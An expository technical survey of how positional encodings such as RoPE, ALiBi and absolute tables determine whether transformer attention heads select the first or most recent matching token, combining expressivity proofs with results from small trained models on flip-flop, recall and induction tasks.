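RoPE's inventors argued that its attention scores decay with distance, which would favor the most recent match. *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?* (Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues, 2024) shows that this argument depends on the query and key vectors having a particular form. Scores decay, with some wobble, when all entries of the query and key are equal, but the expected score is zero at every distance when the entries are independent Gaussian random numbers.

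Each pair of entries contributes a cosine, which falls and then rises again as distance grows. *How Data Shapes RoPE Frequency Usage* (2026) uses $1 - \cos(\theta r)$ to measure how well a pair turning at speed $\theta$ separates distance $r$ from distance 0. This measure grows only until the pair has made half a turn. The fastest pair reaches that point after about three tokens and the slowest after about 31,400, but the slowest pair's cosine hardly changes from one token to the next.

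*LLM Biases* (2026) concludes that distance alone doesn't determine which of two earlier tokens with identical keys gets the higher score. Suppose, for example, that a pair of dimensions turns by 0.1 radians per token and contributes $10\sin(0.1\,r)$ to the score. If the three colors otherwise match equally well, their shares of the attention are as follows.

| Tokens between *green* and the last *lamp* | *Red* | *Blue* | *Green* |
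|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91.1% | 8.4% | 0.5% |
| 31 | 0.4% | 5.1% | 94.5% |

Adding thirty tokens of filler switches the head from the first match to the latest. A real head has many pairs and can use slower ones to keep a consistent preference over a longer range, but the scores of neighboring tokens then differ less.

The match bonus can also change with distance, since it depends on the same cosines. Barbero and colleagues prove that, in a long enough text, a head with a single rotating pair can't reliably focus on a chosen token wherever that token appears. They suggest leaving the slowest pairs unrotated so that those pairs measure content regardless of distance, while the rotating ones can still distinguish between tokens whose content matches equally well.

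RoPE is much better suited to a fixed distance. Barbero and colleagues prove that for any query and any distance, some key makes the score peak at exactly that distance. The construction turns each pair of the key ahead by the angle that the pair covers over that distance. For a previous-token head, the score becomes

$$\sum_p A_p \cos\bigl(g_p\,(r-1)\bigr)$$

All the cosines equal 1 at $r = 1$, so one setting works at every index, whereas the absolute table needed a separate entry for each pair of positions. The fastest-rotating pair of dimensions alone would barely distinguish the previous token from one 45 places back, which would score 99.98% as high because 44 radians is almost exactly seven full turns. Slower pairs remove most of that ambiguity.

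With the T5 bias, a head can select the previous token if the bias for distance 1 is high enough. ALiBi can't select the previous token by its penalty alone, because the current token is always closer and so has a smaller penalty. With slope 1/2 and equal content scores in a long text, the current token gets 39% of the attention and the previous one 24%.

### Why distance can't single out index 3

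Suppose a head should attend to index 3 from every later position, whatever the tokens are. An absolute encoding can do this with a large $b(3)$. Now suppose the head instead has only a distance term $f$, and all content scores are equal.

- From position 4, index 3 is at distance 1 and index 2 at distance 2, so the head needs $f(1) > f(2)$.
- From position 5, index 3 is at distance 2 and index 4 at distance 1, so the head needs $f(2) > f(1)$.

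No function satisfies both conditions. The same argument rules out every other index except 0, which has no token before it. Under a causal mask, position 0 is always the farthest token, so any $f$ that rises with distance gives it the highest score.

Attending sharply to position 0 in this way requires a very large distance term. For position 0 to receive 99% of the attention at every later position $i$, $e^{f(i)}$ must be at least 99 times the sum of the exponentials for all shorter distances, and therefore at least 99 times $e^{f(i-1)}$. The distance term must then rise by at least $\ln 99$, or about 4.6, at every step, which adds up to about 4,700 over 1,024 tokens. An absolute mark on index 0 achieves the same result by raising that position's logit only 11.5 above the others.

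None of the three standard schemes can meet that requirement over a long text. ALiBi's term falls with distance, the T5 bias is flat from 113 tokens on, and RoPE's cosines can't keep rising. But a head can still find a BOS token by content. If the BOS key has an entry that no other key has, the query can give it a lead of 11.5 directly, as Chiang and Cholak's network does for the first symbol of a string. Because that head selects by content rather than by index, moving the BOS token to position 8 would move the attention there too.

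### What happens when a passage moves

Inserting a hundred tokens between the BOS token and the lamp example doesn't change the distances within the example, so a relative encoding's position terms for the three colors stay the same. Egressy and Stühmer describe relative encodings as a special case of absolute ones, in which adding the same number to both positions leaves the score unchanged.

Under an absolute encoding, moving the colors can change every part of the score that contains a position vector. If the score changes linearly with position, the move adds the same amount to each color's score and doesn't affect the attention weights. But if a learned table produces a steep slope only near the start, a head that attends to *green* there could average the three colors when they appear later in the sequence.

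However, *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?* (Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri, 2026) points out that attention weights can depend on absolute position even when the scores don't, because the softmax at position $i$ divides by a sum of $i+1$ terms. If all content scores are equal, the hundred added tokens take 0.7% of the attention in an ALiBi head with slope 1/2, but 90% in a head with no distance term. Adding them doesn't change the ratio between the weights on *red* and *green* in either head.

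Shift invariance is useful for patterns that can occur anywhere in a text, such as a word and the one before it. A relative encoding lets the model learn such a pattern once for all positions. It also suits images, since the distances within an object don't change when the object moves. *Your Transformer May Not be as Powerful as You Expect* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2022) cites several successful models of this kind. Absolute position is preferable when location carries meaning, as with a title on the first line. *Theoretical Analysis of Positional Encodings in Transformer Models* (2025) gives the example of labeling a token by whether it lies in the first quarter of the sequence, a task for which distances between tokens may not be enough.

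### Finding the start without a position table

A network with relative attention can't identify the first position in every text, even with several layers. Luo and colleagues prove this with an input made of identical tokens. The softmax weights sum to one, so each head's average of the identical value vectors is that same vector, whatever the distance terms are. Every later layer also receives identical vectors, so the final output is the same at every position. No such network can output a large number at the first position and zero elsewhere on this input.

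A causal mask doesn't help in this case, because the weights on the unmasked tokens still sum to one. In *cup after cup*, the mask could separate the two cups only because a different word came between them. To fix this, Luo and colleagues multiply the weights after the softmax by a second set of learned numbers that depend on distance, so the weights no longer have to sum to one.

A special first token also breaks the symmetry. Kazemnejad and colleagues use a BOS token to prove that a masked model can recover the input order. In their proof, all keys are identical, so a head spreads its attention evenly. Only BOS has a nonzero value, so the head outputs $1/t$ at the $t$-th token, and a feed-forward layer converts $1/t$ into $t$.

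In a later layer, Kazemnejad and colleagues use these numbers to build a distance term. The query at the $t$-th token contains $(1,\ -t)$ and the key at the $j$-th contains $(j,\ 1)$, which gives

$$(1,\ -t)\cdot(j,\ 1) = j - t = -(t-j)$$

This is ALiBi's penalty with a slope of 1, in a model with no position encoding. Reversing the signs in the query would favor the first match. The proof is weakest where it converts $1/t$ into $t$, because that step relies on a general theorem that a wide enough feed-forward layer can approximate any function. Barbero and colleagues regard this reliance as a practical limitation.

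Yang and colleagues, in their work on simulating hard attention, find the start without a BOS token. Their position vectors need only an entry that alternates between $-1$ and $1$. This is technically an absolute code, since it depends on the index, but it has just two values and can't by itself distinguish position 1 from position 3. A head spreads its attention evenly over the current and earlier tokens, whose values are $1, -1, 1, -1$ and so on, counting from position 1. Its output at the first five positions is

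$$1,\quad 0,\quad \tfrac{1}{3},\quad 0,\quad \tfrac{1}{5}$$

The output is 1 at the first position and never more than 1/3 after it. A feed-forward layer can turn this into an exact mark by mapping 1 to 1 and everything up to 1/3 to 0. The gap of 2/3 doesn't shrink as the text gets longer, and the method works even if all the tokens are identical. A second head that averages the mark evenly then produces $1/i$ at position $i$, the same signal the BOS construction provides.

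Once the start of the sequence is marked, a network with relative encodings can select index 3. Previous-token heads in three successive layers could each copy the mark one position further along, and a head in a fourth layer could then find it by content. The impossibility proof therefore limits what the distance term of a single head can do, and a deeper network can get around that limit.

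## Theory: why the first and the latest match are not equally hard

In a network with a causal mask and no position encoding, the latest match is harder to find than the first. The network can find the first match by content, but it can find the latest only if its heads are already biased toward recent tokens. By contrast, if a head's scores slope with position, changing the sign of the slope switches the head from the latest match to the first.

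### Breaking ties by rule

*Unique Hard Attention* (Jerad, Svete and colleagues, 2025) compares the two targets in an idealized transformer with hard attention and either leftmost or rightmost tie-breaking. The transformer has no position encoding, so all information about order comes from the causal mask. The mask is strict, so a position can attend to earlier positions but not to itself. The network also has finite precision, meaning it stores each number in a fixed number of bits, however long the text is.

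In the text *write a write b read*, the five tokens are at positions 1 to 5. A head at *read* that looks for letters matches the *a* at position 2 and the *b* at position 4 equally well. It attends to *a* under leftmost tie-breaking and to *b* under rightmost tie-breaking. If the text records successive values of a variable, *b* is the current value.

### Finding the first match in two steps

A network with only rightmost tie-breaking can still find the *a*. Jerad and colleagues do it with two attention operations. In the first, every position checks whether any match comes before it and stores the result. In the second, *read* attends to the one match that has no earlier match.

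| Position | Token | Match? | Earlier match? | Match with none earlier? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | write | no | no | no |
| 2 | a | yes | no | yes |
| 3 | write | no | yes | no |
| 4 | b | yes | yes | no |
| 5 | read | no | yes | no |

Only position 2 is left, so *read* attends to it. The direction of tie-breaking doesn't affect either operation, because any earlier match gives the same answer in the first, and the second has only one candidate.

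A leftmost head can't always do what a rightmost head does. A rightmost head can read the previous token by treating every token as a match, since the previous token is the latest of the earlier ones. A leftmost head would need the previous token to be the only match among the earlier tokens. Position 2 would then have to be a match when the head reads from position 3, but not when it reads from position 4, where position 3 must be the only match.

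More layers don't solve the problem. Jerad and colleagues prove that repeating a vector later in the text never changes what a leftmost head reads, because the head always attends to the first occurrence. Suppose a text keeps alternating between *write a* and *write b*. After two writes, every token in the pattern has appeared, so a third write can't affect a one-layer network's output at *read*. In deeper networks, early positions acquire distinct vectors, but each layer postpones the failure by at most two writes. A five-layer network gives the same output at *read* after eleven writes as after ten, although the current value has changed from *b* to *a*.

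### What each rule can express

The difference can be described exactly with two operators from linear temporal logic, a notation for statements about order that are true or false at each position of a sequence. "Some time before", written $\mathbf{P}\,\varphi$, means that $\varphi$ was true at some earlier position. "Since", written $\varphi\,\mathbf{S}\,\psi$, means that $\psi$ was true at some earlier position and $\varphi$ has been true at every position in between.

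Let $M$ stand for "this token is a match" and $V$ for the property the head should report, such as "this token is an *a*". When there is at least one match, these formulas test the first and the latest:

$$\text{first match: } \mathbf{P}(M \wedge \neg \mathbf{P}M \wedge V) \qquad\quad \text{latest match: } (\neg M)\,\mathbf{S}\,(M \wedge V)$$

The first match stays the first match however much text follows, so a network can mark it permanently. The latest match keeps its status only until another match appears, at which point a mark stored at the token would become wrong. The formula therefore has to account for the text between the token and the query.

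Yang, Chiang and Angluin (2023) prove in *Masked Hard-Attention Transformers Recognize Exactly the Star-Free Languages* that rightmost attention with a strict causal mask can express everything in linear temporal logic and recognizes exactly the star-free languages. These are the sets of strings that one can build from single symbols using union, concatenation and complement, without unlimited repetition. The set of strings that repeat *ab* is star-free because it contains exactly the strings of *a*s and *b*s that don't start with *b*, end with *a*, or contain *aa* or *bb*. The set of strings made of an even number of *a*s is not star-free.

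One of their example programs is close to an induction head. Its input alternates letters and digits, as in *a3b2b1a2*. For each digit, the program takes the letter just before it and outputs the digit that followed the most recent earlier copy of that letter. At the final *2*, it outputs *3*. The program first reads the previous token and then selects the latest match. Both steps depend on rightmost tie-breaking.

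Jerad and colleagues prove that leftmost attention matches the fragment of the logic whose only temporal operator is "some time before". This fragment corresponds to finite-state machines that never return to a state they have left. A machine that stores the first write can enter the state "first value *a*" and stay there, but one that tracks the latest write has to move back and forth between *a* and *b*.

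The asymmetry comes from the mask. Selecting the match nearest to the query is the more powerful rule, so if positions could attend only to later tokens, leftmost attention would be stronger.

### Softmax belongs with the leftmost rule

Real transformers use softmax attention, not hard attention. *Characterizing the Expressivity of Transformer Language Models* (Li and Cotterell, 2025) proves that finite-precision softmax attention, again with a strict mask and no position encoding, also matches the "some time before" fragment, as does average-hard attention.

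| Attention under a strict causal mask | Temporal operator | Can check that a text starts with *a* | Can check that a text ends with *a* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rightmost hard | since | yes | yes |
| Leftmost hard | some time before | yes | no |
| Average hard | some time before | yes | no |
| Softmax, finite precision | some time before | yes | no |

When matches tie, a softmax head averages them rather than preferring the first. A softmax network still has the same power as a leftmost one because the two-step method only has to detect whether a match exists, and an average is enough for that.

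The proof must account for finite precision. Softmax weights spread over enough tokens round to zero, so only a limited number can be nonzero. A head looking for any earlier match would then fail if there were too many matches. Li and Cotterell fix this with a second layer that searches only among matches where the first head still worked, of which there are never too many. Rounding also undermines the methods that recover a position from the signal $1/i$, because neighboring values eventually round to the same number. *Knee-Deep in C-RASP* (2025) instead leaves numbers that scale as $n$ or $1/n$ unrounded, so its heads can attend evenly over texts of any length.

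Li and Cotterell also trained five-layer networks of this kind on strings of up to 40 symbols and tested them on lengths from 41 to 500. On strings defined by their first symbol, the best of 15 runs was 100% accurate and the average was 99.4%. On strings defined by their last symbol, the best run reached 64.8%. An LSTM, a recurrent network that processes symbols one at a time, reached 100% on both tasks. The strings were short enough for 32-bit attention to cover them entirely without rounding to zero, so the theorem didn't rule out success at the tested lengths, but the trained networks still had the weakness it predicts.

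Most language models let a position attend to itself, which makes them weaker than the idealized network. With this non-strict mask and no position encoding, a network can't distinguish the first symbol of a text from an immediate repetition of it. In recognizing strings that begin with *bb*, Li and Cotterell's best run scored 100% with a strict mask and 95.8% without one.

### Does this explain how trained models behave?

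Jerad and colleagues suggest that their result explains why transformers have trouble with flip-flop tasks, in which they must repeat the most recently written symbol. They suggest it also explains the success of encodings such as ALiBi, which favor recent tokens and so approximate rightmost tie-breaking.

The proofs leave out position encodings, but the models have them, so the explanation needs a test with encodings included. *Characterizing the Expressivity of Local Attention in Transformers* (Li and Cotterell, 2026) reports such a test, with the same network size and string lengths. In some networks every head could attend to all earlier tokens, and in others half the heads could read only the previous token. The table gives the best run's accuracy.

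| Encoding | First symbol, all heads global | Last symbol, all heads global | Last symbol, half the heads previous-token only |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 67.1% | 100% |
| Sinusoidal | 100% | 52.0% | 100% |
| RoPE | 99.9% | 57.0% | 100% |

Neither encoding removed the asymmetry, and on the last symbol both did worse than no encoding. This supports the idea that trained networks have trouble locating recent tokens. But the theorem can't fully explain this trouble, because Barbero and colleagues proved that a head with RoPE can put nearly all its attention on the previous token. The networks either didn't learn such a head or learned one that stopped working beyond 40 symbols. With sinusoidal vectors, every index past 40 was also new to the network.

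The last symbol is the easiest kind of latest match, since nothing separates it from the query. Another of Li and Cotterell's tasks puts filler in between. The last symbol other than *c* or *d* must be an *a*, and no *c* may come before it. This task requires the full "since" operator, and a previous-token head isn't enough. No network solved it at every length. The best run made no errors up to length 455, using a network with no position encoding and half its heads limited to the last two tokens.

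Jerad and colleagues' point about ALiBi is still only plausible, because the experiment didn't include ALiBi. It did show that previous-token heads, an extreme form of preference for recent tokens, fix the last-symbol task. Limiting half the heads to the previous token also helped in a small test on ordinary text, using GPT-2-sized models trained on WikiText-2, a small set of Wikipedia articles. Perplexity, a measure of prediction error, fell by 11.5 to 69.7, depending on the encoding. Li and Cotterell treat this as a sanity check, because larger models or more data could change the result.

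### What position labels add

With finite precision, a position vector of fixed size has only finitely many possible values, so an absolute encoding gives each index one of a finite number of labels. Li and Cotterell showed in 2025 that, in logical terms, this adds statements about a single position, such as "this index is even". A relative encoding adds statements about pairs of positions, such as "these two are one apart".

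Position encodings make attention more powerful. Yang, Chiang and Angluin show that sinusoids with rational frequencies, which repeat exactly, let hard attention recognize strings made up only of an even number of *a*s. The frequencies of the 2017 encoding are not rational. *Benefits and Limitations of Communication in Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2025) shows that hard attention with position encodings can simulate any finite-precision softmax network with bounded absolute encodings, so limits on such hard attention also apply to those networks. It is still unknown exactly how much power the common encodings give a softmax network, and *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) leaves this question to future work for both sinusoidal vectors and RoPE.

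A finite set of labels can't rank the positions of an arbitrarily long text, because some positions must share a label. Suppose the labels are "odd" and "even" and a leftmost head at position 500 looks for the previous token. If it restricts its search to odd positions, it will read position 1 instead of position 499. The *Cookbook*'s two-head method worked with the same labels only because its heads also selected the latest match. A slope has a similar limit, because a 16-bit score has at most 65,536 possible values, so among 65,537 equally good matches at least two must tie.

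A few labels are enough when a head has only a few tokens to choose from. Suppose a head can attend only to the last four tokens and the labels repeat in the order 0, 1, 2, 3. A query at a position labeled 2 can look for label 1, which only the previous token has in that window. Li and Cotterell prove that this works for any window no longer than the cycle of labels. Their experiments partly fit this result. In networks where half the heads had a four-token window, the best run on the last-symbol task reached 99.1% accuracy without an encoding, 100% with RoPE and 94.2% with sinusoidal vectors.

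A fixed maximum length limits the number of candidates too. If a text never exceeds $N$ tokens, every index can have its own label. Let $L_j$ mean "this is position $j$". The latest match then has property $V$ exactly when the following formula is true:

$$\bigvee_{j=1}^{N}\Bigl[\mathbf{P}(L_j \wedge M \wedge V)\;\wedge\;\neg\bigvee_{k>j}\mathbf{P}(L_k \wedge M)\Bigr]$$

The formula is true when there is a match with property $V$ at some position $j$ and no match at any later position up to the query. It uses only "some time before", so a finite-precision softmax network can compute it. The impossibility result therefore does not apply to GPT-2, whose table has 1,024 position vectors.

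Checking every index separately would take 2,048 "some time before" tests for 1,024 tokens. A single head can replace all of these tests by using a slope, if the scores can be large enough. Yang, Strobl and colleagues use such slopes to compute any "since" formula with softmax, if the position vectors or the scaling of the scores grow with the length of the text. With a fixed maximum length, that growing factor becomes a constant, which a head's learned matrices could in principle supply.

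## Experiments: small models trained with each kind of encoding

In theory, an absolute encoding can make a head read either the first or the latest matching token, depending on the sign of a slope. Experiments are needed to show which one training produces. Several groups have trained very small transformers on artificial sequences, where they control how many tokens match, where those tokens appear, and whether it matters which one a head reads.

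### Five copies of one subject

Vasudeva, Deora and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Contextual Recall in Transformers*, trained networks consisting of one attention layer with three heads, once with a relative encoding and once with an absolute one. Each training sequence gives five facts about one subject, such as the Parthenon. Each fact takes up 13 tokens: the subject, ten filler tokens, a separator and the attribute, such as *Greece*. A relation token, such as *country*, replaces a randomly chosen filler token and indicates the type of attribute.

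At the separator, the network has to predict the attribute, so it needs both the subject and the current relation. The subject is the same in all five facts, so a head can read any copy of it that has appeared so far. The relation usually changes from one fact to the next, so only the latest relation token is reliable.

Proposition 1 of the paper gives weights that solve the task. For a query at a separator in position $i$, two of the heads score position $j$ as follows:

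$$s^{\text{relation}}_{ij} = \beta\,[\,j \text{ holds a relation}\,] + \beta\,[\,i-j \le 11\,]$$

$$s^{\text{subject}}_{ij} = \beta\,[\,j \text{ holds a subject}\,]$$

Each bracket equals 1 if its condition is true and 0 otherwise, and $\beta$ is a large number. The distance condition is true for tokens in the current fact, back to its subject. The latest relation token meets both conditions and scores $2\beta$, while older relation tokens and the rest of the current fact score $\beta$. With $\beta = 5$ and all five facts in view, the latest relation token gets 91% of the attention.

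The subject head in this construction has no position term. It spreads its attention evenly over all copies of the subject, which does no harm because the copies all carry the same information.

The relation head then adds 1 to the output score of every attribute of the right type, and the subject head subtracts 1 from every attribute that doesn't belong to the subject. For the Parthenon and *country*, Greece ends up at 1, Italy and the year the Parthenon was built at 0, and the year the Colosseum was built at −1. The third head handles positions where the next token is a filler token, a separator or a subject.

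The trained networks divided the work in the same way, except that their subject heads didn't spread their attention evenly. The subject head concentrated on the most recent copy of the subject with the relative encoding, and on the first copy with the absolute encoding. In both networks, another head read the most recent relation token.

Every copy of the subject leads to the right answer, so the task didn't require the preference each network learned for the first or most recent copy. A head with an absolute encoding can also find the latest match when the task requires it. A relation head did so in the same layer as the head that read the first subject.

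The evidence for the two preferences consists of attention maps for individual sequences. Vasudeva and colleagues also found that the heads' outputs closely matched those of the construction over several sequences, but this comparison can't distinguish one copy of the subject from another.

### What stays constant in the data

A likely reason for the different preferences is the fixed layout of the sequences, though Vasudeva and colleagues didn't test this. The five separators and the subjects they could draw on are as follows, with positions counted from 0.

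| Separator | First subject: index | First subject: distance | Latest subject: index | Latest subject: distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0 | 11 | 0 | 11 |
| 24 | 0 | 24 | 13 | 11 |
| 37 | 0 | 37 | 26 | 11 |
| 50 | 0 | 50 | 39 | 11 |
| 63 | 0 | 63 | 52 | 11 |

The first subject is always at index 0, so an absolute encoding can single it out with one number that marks that index. A relative encoding can likewise single out the latest subject, which is always at distance 11, with the single term for that distance.

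Training would also strengthen the numbers for index 0 and distance 11 most often. Index 0 holds a usable subject in all five predictions, index 13 in four and index 52 in only one. Distance 11 leads to a subject in all five, and distance 63 in only one. Early in training, when a head still attends to many irrelevant tokens, anything that moves attention onto a subject improves the prediction, so the number that helps in the most predictions should grow fastest.

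If this inference is right, the head with the absolute encoding may always attend to position 0 rather than finding the first match. The sequences have no BOS token, so the first subject is at position 0 and both behaviors would produce the same attention map. A head that always attends to the token 11 places back would also appear to select the latest subject. Adding random amounts of filler at the front and varying the length of the facts would distinguish these cases, but the format described for this experiment includes neither.

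In their main experiments, which used larger networks, Vasudeva and colleagues gave each fact a 20% chance of being replaced with pure filler. If they did the same here, the first subject was at index 0 in about 80% of sequences. That would weaken the regularity, but index 0 would still be by far the most common position for the first subject.

The comparison also calls for caution because the two networks may differ in more than their encoding. Both had 256 subjects, eight types of attribute and heads of width 256. But the networks in the main text, which use the relative encoding, were set to pretrain for 2,000 steps, while the default elsewhere is 5,000. One attribute type also had 32 possible values in the main text and 256 in the appendix, where the absolute encoding appears.

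The paper shows one network of each kind and notes that a different random seed can lead to a different mechanism, in which the subject head raises the subject's own attributes instead of lowering all the others. With 2,048 subjects, recall was still perfect, but the heads matched the construction less closely. The relative encoding added a separate vector to the keys for each distance. This resembles an ungrouped T5 bias more than RoPE or ALiBi, neither of which has an independent setting for distance 11.

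### When only the latest subject is right

Vasudeva and colleagues then finetuned both networks on a task where the choice of subject matters, because only the latest one gives the right answer. Each sequence lists five pairs, such as *Colosseum* and *Italy*, with a separator between subject and attribute. It ends with a sixth subject, and the network has to supply that subject's attribute, of the same type as the earlier ones.

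The subject head with the absolute encoding switched from attending to the first subject to attending to the latest, while the one with the relative encoding continued to attend to the latest. Finetuning used half of the 256 subjects, and both networks generalized to the other half. The relation heads no longer had relation tokens to attend to, so they attended to the attributes in the earlier pairs and got the type from those.

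For the relative encoding, the paper works out how the first finetuning step changes the subject head. The calculation starts from the construction, in which the head attends equally to all six subjects. Averaged over all sequences, the step favors no particular subject, because each is as likely to help as any other. The position terms of the five earlier subjects don't change on average either. What remains is a bonus for the position just before the final separator. As a fraction of the match bonus $\beta$, it is

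$$\eta \cdot \frac{1}{m}\Bigl(1 - \frac{1}{U}\Bigr)$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, $m$ is the number of subjects in the sequence and $U$ is the number of possible attributes of one type. With six subjects and 32 attributes, the bonus is 0.16 times the learning rate. The factor $1 - 1/U$ accounts for the probability $1/U$ that an earlier subject has the right attribute by chance. In this idealized setting, gradient descent produces a tie-breaking term as soon as the content match leaves several candidates and only one is right.

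Every finetuning sequence has 17 tokens before the answer, so the right subject is always at index 15 as well as one place before the separator. The head with the absolute encoding could therefore find it just by attending to index 15. The head clearly can stop attending to the first subject when the task requires it, but these sequences don't test whether it would find the latest subject in a list of three or ten pairs.

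### Recalling the latest write

An older task rules out such shortcuts, because the latest match has neither a fixed index nor a fixed distance from the query. In *Exposing Attention Glitches with Flip-Flop Language Modeling*, Liu, Ash and colleagues (2023) used sequences of 256 instructions, each followed by a bit. *Write* stores its bit and *ignore* does nothing. After *read*, the model has to output the bit that the latest *write* stored.

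In training, 80% of the instructions were *ignore* and the rest were split between *write* and *read*, so there was a write about every 20 tokens. The tests used two kinds of sequence that are rare under these proportions: sparse sequences, with 98% *ignore* and a write about every 200 tokens, and dense sequences, with 10% *ignore* and a write every four or five tokens.

The main transformer had six layers, eight heads per layer and 19 million parameters. It seemed to learn the task perfectly on ordinary sequences but made scattered errors on both sparse and dense ones. The error rate varied greatly between random seeds, and even between stages of the same run. A one-layer LSTM trained on a twentieth as much data made no errors in any of 100 runs.

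Liu and colleagues trained 10,625 transformers with different settings. Training on the rare kinds of sequence was the only approach that came close to removing the errors, and even then just 6 of 25 runs had none. Larger networks and additional ordinary data helped much less. Heavy dropout on the embeddings and a penalty for spreading attention widely were the most effective changes on sparse sequences, while fixed position vectors helped most on dense ones.

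The two kinds of error probably have different causes. A sparse sequence has few writes, but the head has to pick one out from hundreds of irrelevant tokens, so its attention is easily diluted. A dense sequence has about 115 writes, and the latest may be only two tokens after the one before it, so the head needs a position term steep enough to separate close neighbors. If the fixed vectors were sinusoids like those of 2017, they would change smoothly with position, while a learned table can be uneven. That might explain why fixed vectors helped on dense sequences, but the experiments didn't isolate this effect.

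In a simpler version of the task, each token is a *write 0*, a *write 1* or a blank, and one head can solve it by reading the latest write. Liu and colleagues trained one-head networks on it with the penalty for spread-out attention. In one example, the head attended to a write near the beginning instead of the latest one. They suspect that the causal mask gives early positions too much emphasis. An early token is visible to more queries than a late one, which is the same imbalance that favors index 0 in the five-fact sequences. This one example doesn't show how common the error is.

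Other heads attended to the correct write early in a long sequence but later put all their attention on incorrect ones. The paper proves that even hard attention can fail this way in one-layer networks whose position signal grows linearly, unless the weights satisfy an exact orthogonality condition.

An inexact match can override recency. Suppose, for example, that the score rises by 0.1 per token and *write 0* matches the query better than *write 1* by 0.5. An older *write 0* then outscores a newer *write 1* whenever they are fewer than five tokens apart. Such a head would do well when writes are far apart but fail often when they are close together.

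Language models of the time with around ten billion parameters could also do the task when it appeared in ordinary words, but they made occasional errors, more often in longer sequences. Jerad and colleagues' theorem on leftmost attention may explain these errors.

### Reading a token by its index

In the FIRST task, by contrast, the target is at a fixed index, so the network doesn't need to match any content. Chiang and Cholak trained two-layer networks with 16-entry vectors on this task. They supplied the position vectors from their hand-built solution, including the entry that marks the first symbol, so the networks only had to learn to use that mark.

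Training strings had 10, 30, 100 or 300 symbols, and test strings had 1,000. Over 20 runs, the networks trained on 10-symbol strings did barely better than guessing. Networks trained on shorter strings gave the first symbol less attention in the test.

Chiang and Cholak explain the failure with a network in which the other tokens also contribute to the output. If the first symbol's attention score is higher than every other token's by $c$, its weight is $e^c$ times each of theirs. To guarantee that the first symbol determines the output, its weight must exceed the combined weight of all the other tokens, which requires $c$ to be above 2.3 for 10 symbols and above 6.9 for 1,000.

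A lead of 2.3 gives the first symbol ten times the weight of any other symbol. In a random string of 1,000 symbols, the numbers of zeros and ones among the other 999 typically differ by about 30, so the first symbol's weight is usually too small to determine the output. Such a network would classify about 62% of strings correctly. This is consistent with the poor result for training on strings of 10 symbols, although a trained network may not learn exactly the smallest sufficient lead.

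With the scores multiplied by $\log n$, the networks classified the 1,000-symbol strings perfectly after training on any of the four lengths.

The same change had a modest effect on translation from English to Vietnamese. After training on sentences of up to 20 tokens, the change raised the score on longer sentences from 11.4 to 12.4 BLEU, a measure of overlap with reference translations. When training and test sentences had the same range of lengths, it made no significant difference (32.5 against 32.6). A model can therefore easily use an absolute mark on one index, but training makes the lead only as large as the training lengths require.

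A series of blog posts from January 2026 examined how much a network can do without any such mark. In *Sparse attention 2*, Ziming Liu trained a single attention layer with no position encoding to copy the token before the last from a short random sequence. The layer learned to avoid the current token by arranging the token embeddings on a circle and giving each token its lowest score with itself. This solved the task for two-token sequences, but in longer ones the layer had to guess among the earlier tokens.

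The next experiment, in Liu's *Sparse attention 4*, added learned position vectors with two entries each, for sequences of four tokens. The vector for the previous token moved in the opposite direction from the other three, and the head's matrices came to favor opposite directions. The layer could then copy the previous token fairly well. It did worse with a larger vocabulary or longer sequences, and better with longer vectors. But the query always came from the last of the four tokens, so the previous token was always the third, and the layer could succeed by learning a fixed index.

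Adding layers partly makes up for a missing position encoding. In *Sparse attention 7*, Liu trained ten networks without one, each to retrieve the token at a different position in a random sequence of ten. Networks with one layer could retrieve only the last token. Those with two or three layers could retrieve the first and the last, but not those in between. The causal mask is the only source of order in these networks, and it distinguishes the first token from all others because that token can attend only to itself.

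Liu proposes this as a simple mechanism behind "lost in the middle", the tendency of language models to make poor use of information in the middle of a long text. The proposal needs more support because ordinary language models have feed-forward layers and residual connections, which add each layer's input to its output. When the networks had these too, irregular peaks replaced the regular pattern.

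### A previous-token head that fails halfway

A previous-token head in real text must work at every position, so it can't rely on a single index. Wang and Sato (2025), in *Rethinking Associative Memory Mechanism in Induction Head*, tested this with two-layer networks of about half a million parameters. Their sequences consist of characters with the statistics of Shakespeare's text. In each sequence, five characters serve as triggers, and each trigger is followed by the same output character every time it appears. After a trigger's first occurrence, a network can predict its output character with a previous-token head in layer one and an induction head in layer two.

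The networks were trained on sequences of 256 characters. For the absolute encoding, the first-layer weights were then checked at each position to see whether they gave the highest score to the position just before it. Most of these associations were missing between positions 128 and 256, although those positions had occurred throughout training. With the relative encoding, more than 90% of the desired associations were present, and the head read the previous token wherever it was in the sequence.

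The lookup table from the theory explains much of the difference. The absolute encoding needs 255 entries, one for each position after the first. The relative encoding in this experiment adds to each key a fixed random vector for its distance from the query. The query contains only the current character, so this encoding needs one entry per character, at most 65, and each works at every position.

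A theorem that Wang and Sato take from Bietti and colleagues shows why late entries stay weak. After one step of gradient descent, the table entry that directs position $t$ to position $t-1$ is proportional to

$$\frac{1}{t}\left[P(t_q = t-1)\Bigl(1-\frac{1}{t}\Bigr) + O\Bigl(\frac{1}{V}\Bigr)\right]$$

where $t_q$ is the position of a trigger's first occurrence and $V$ is the number of different characters. The factor $1/t$ arises because an untrained head spreads its attention evenly over $t$ tokens, so any one of them has little influence on the prediction. If the probabilities are equal, the entry for position 200 is about a tenth as strong as the one for position 20. The probability itself also tends to be small for late positions, because most triggers have already appeared by then.

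With the relative encoding, the corresponding formula is a sum over all positions, so what the head learns near the start also applies at position 200.

Both formulas describe a single step in a simplified training procedure, and the experiment lasted only 1,000 steps. Longer training might fill in more of the table.

A second test used training sequences of 128 characters and test sequences of 256. The first row covers the first 128 characters of each test sequence, and the second row covers all 256.

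| Accuracy on repeated output characters | Absolute | Relative |
|---|---|---|
| Positions up to 128 | 82.8% | 87.3% |
| Positions up to 256 | 79.3% | 89.7% |

The model with absolute encodings stopped attending to the previous token after about position 100. Its accuracy fell only slightly, probably because most triggers also occur early in the sequence, where the previous-token head still works, and one early pair is enough to predict the output character later. Wang and Sato point out that the model fails when a trigger first appears after position 128.

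This suggests that an absolute encoding could indirectly favor the first match. Suppose the lamp example were spread over 256 tokens, with *red* near the start and *green* after position 128. Only *red* would then carry the information that *lamp* came before it. The induction head would read *red* without needing a tie-breaking term, because *green* would no longer register as a match.

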